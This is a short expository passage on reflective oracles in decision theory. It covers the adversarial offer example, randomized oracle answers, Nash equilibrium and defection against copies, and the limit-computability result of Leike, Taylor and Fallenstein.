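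In the adversarial offer, the agent's program can ask the oracle whether the program takes the sure option with probability above 1/2. It takes the risky option if the answer is yes and the sure option if the answer is no. Always answering yes would be wrong because the program would never take the sure option, and always answering no would be wrong because the program would always take it. If the oracle answers yes half the time, the program takes the sure option with probability exactly 1/2, so a random answer is allowed.

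The agent's expected reward is 0.5, less than the 0.5625 it could get by choosing p = 0.75. It compares the two options as if the prediction were fixed, although changing its own probabilities would change the prediction. For a similar reason, agents built this way reach a Nash equilibrium when they play one another, and so defect against exact copies in the prisoner's dilemma. The random answers remove the contradiction but do not settle the dispute about copies.

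No computer program can be a reflective oracle. In 2016 Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein showed that a program can approach one by revising its answers indefinitely, though there is no general way to tell how close its current answers are.
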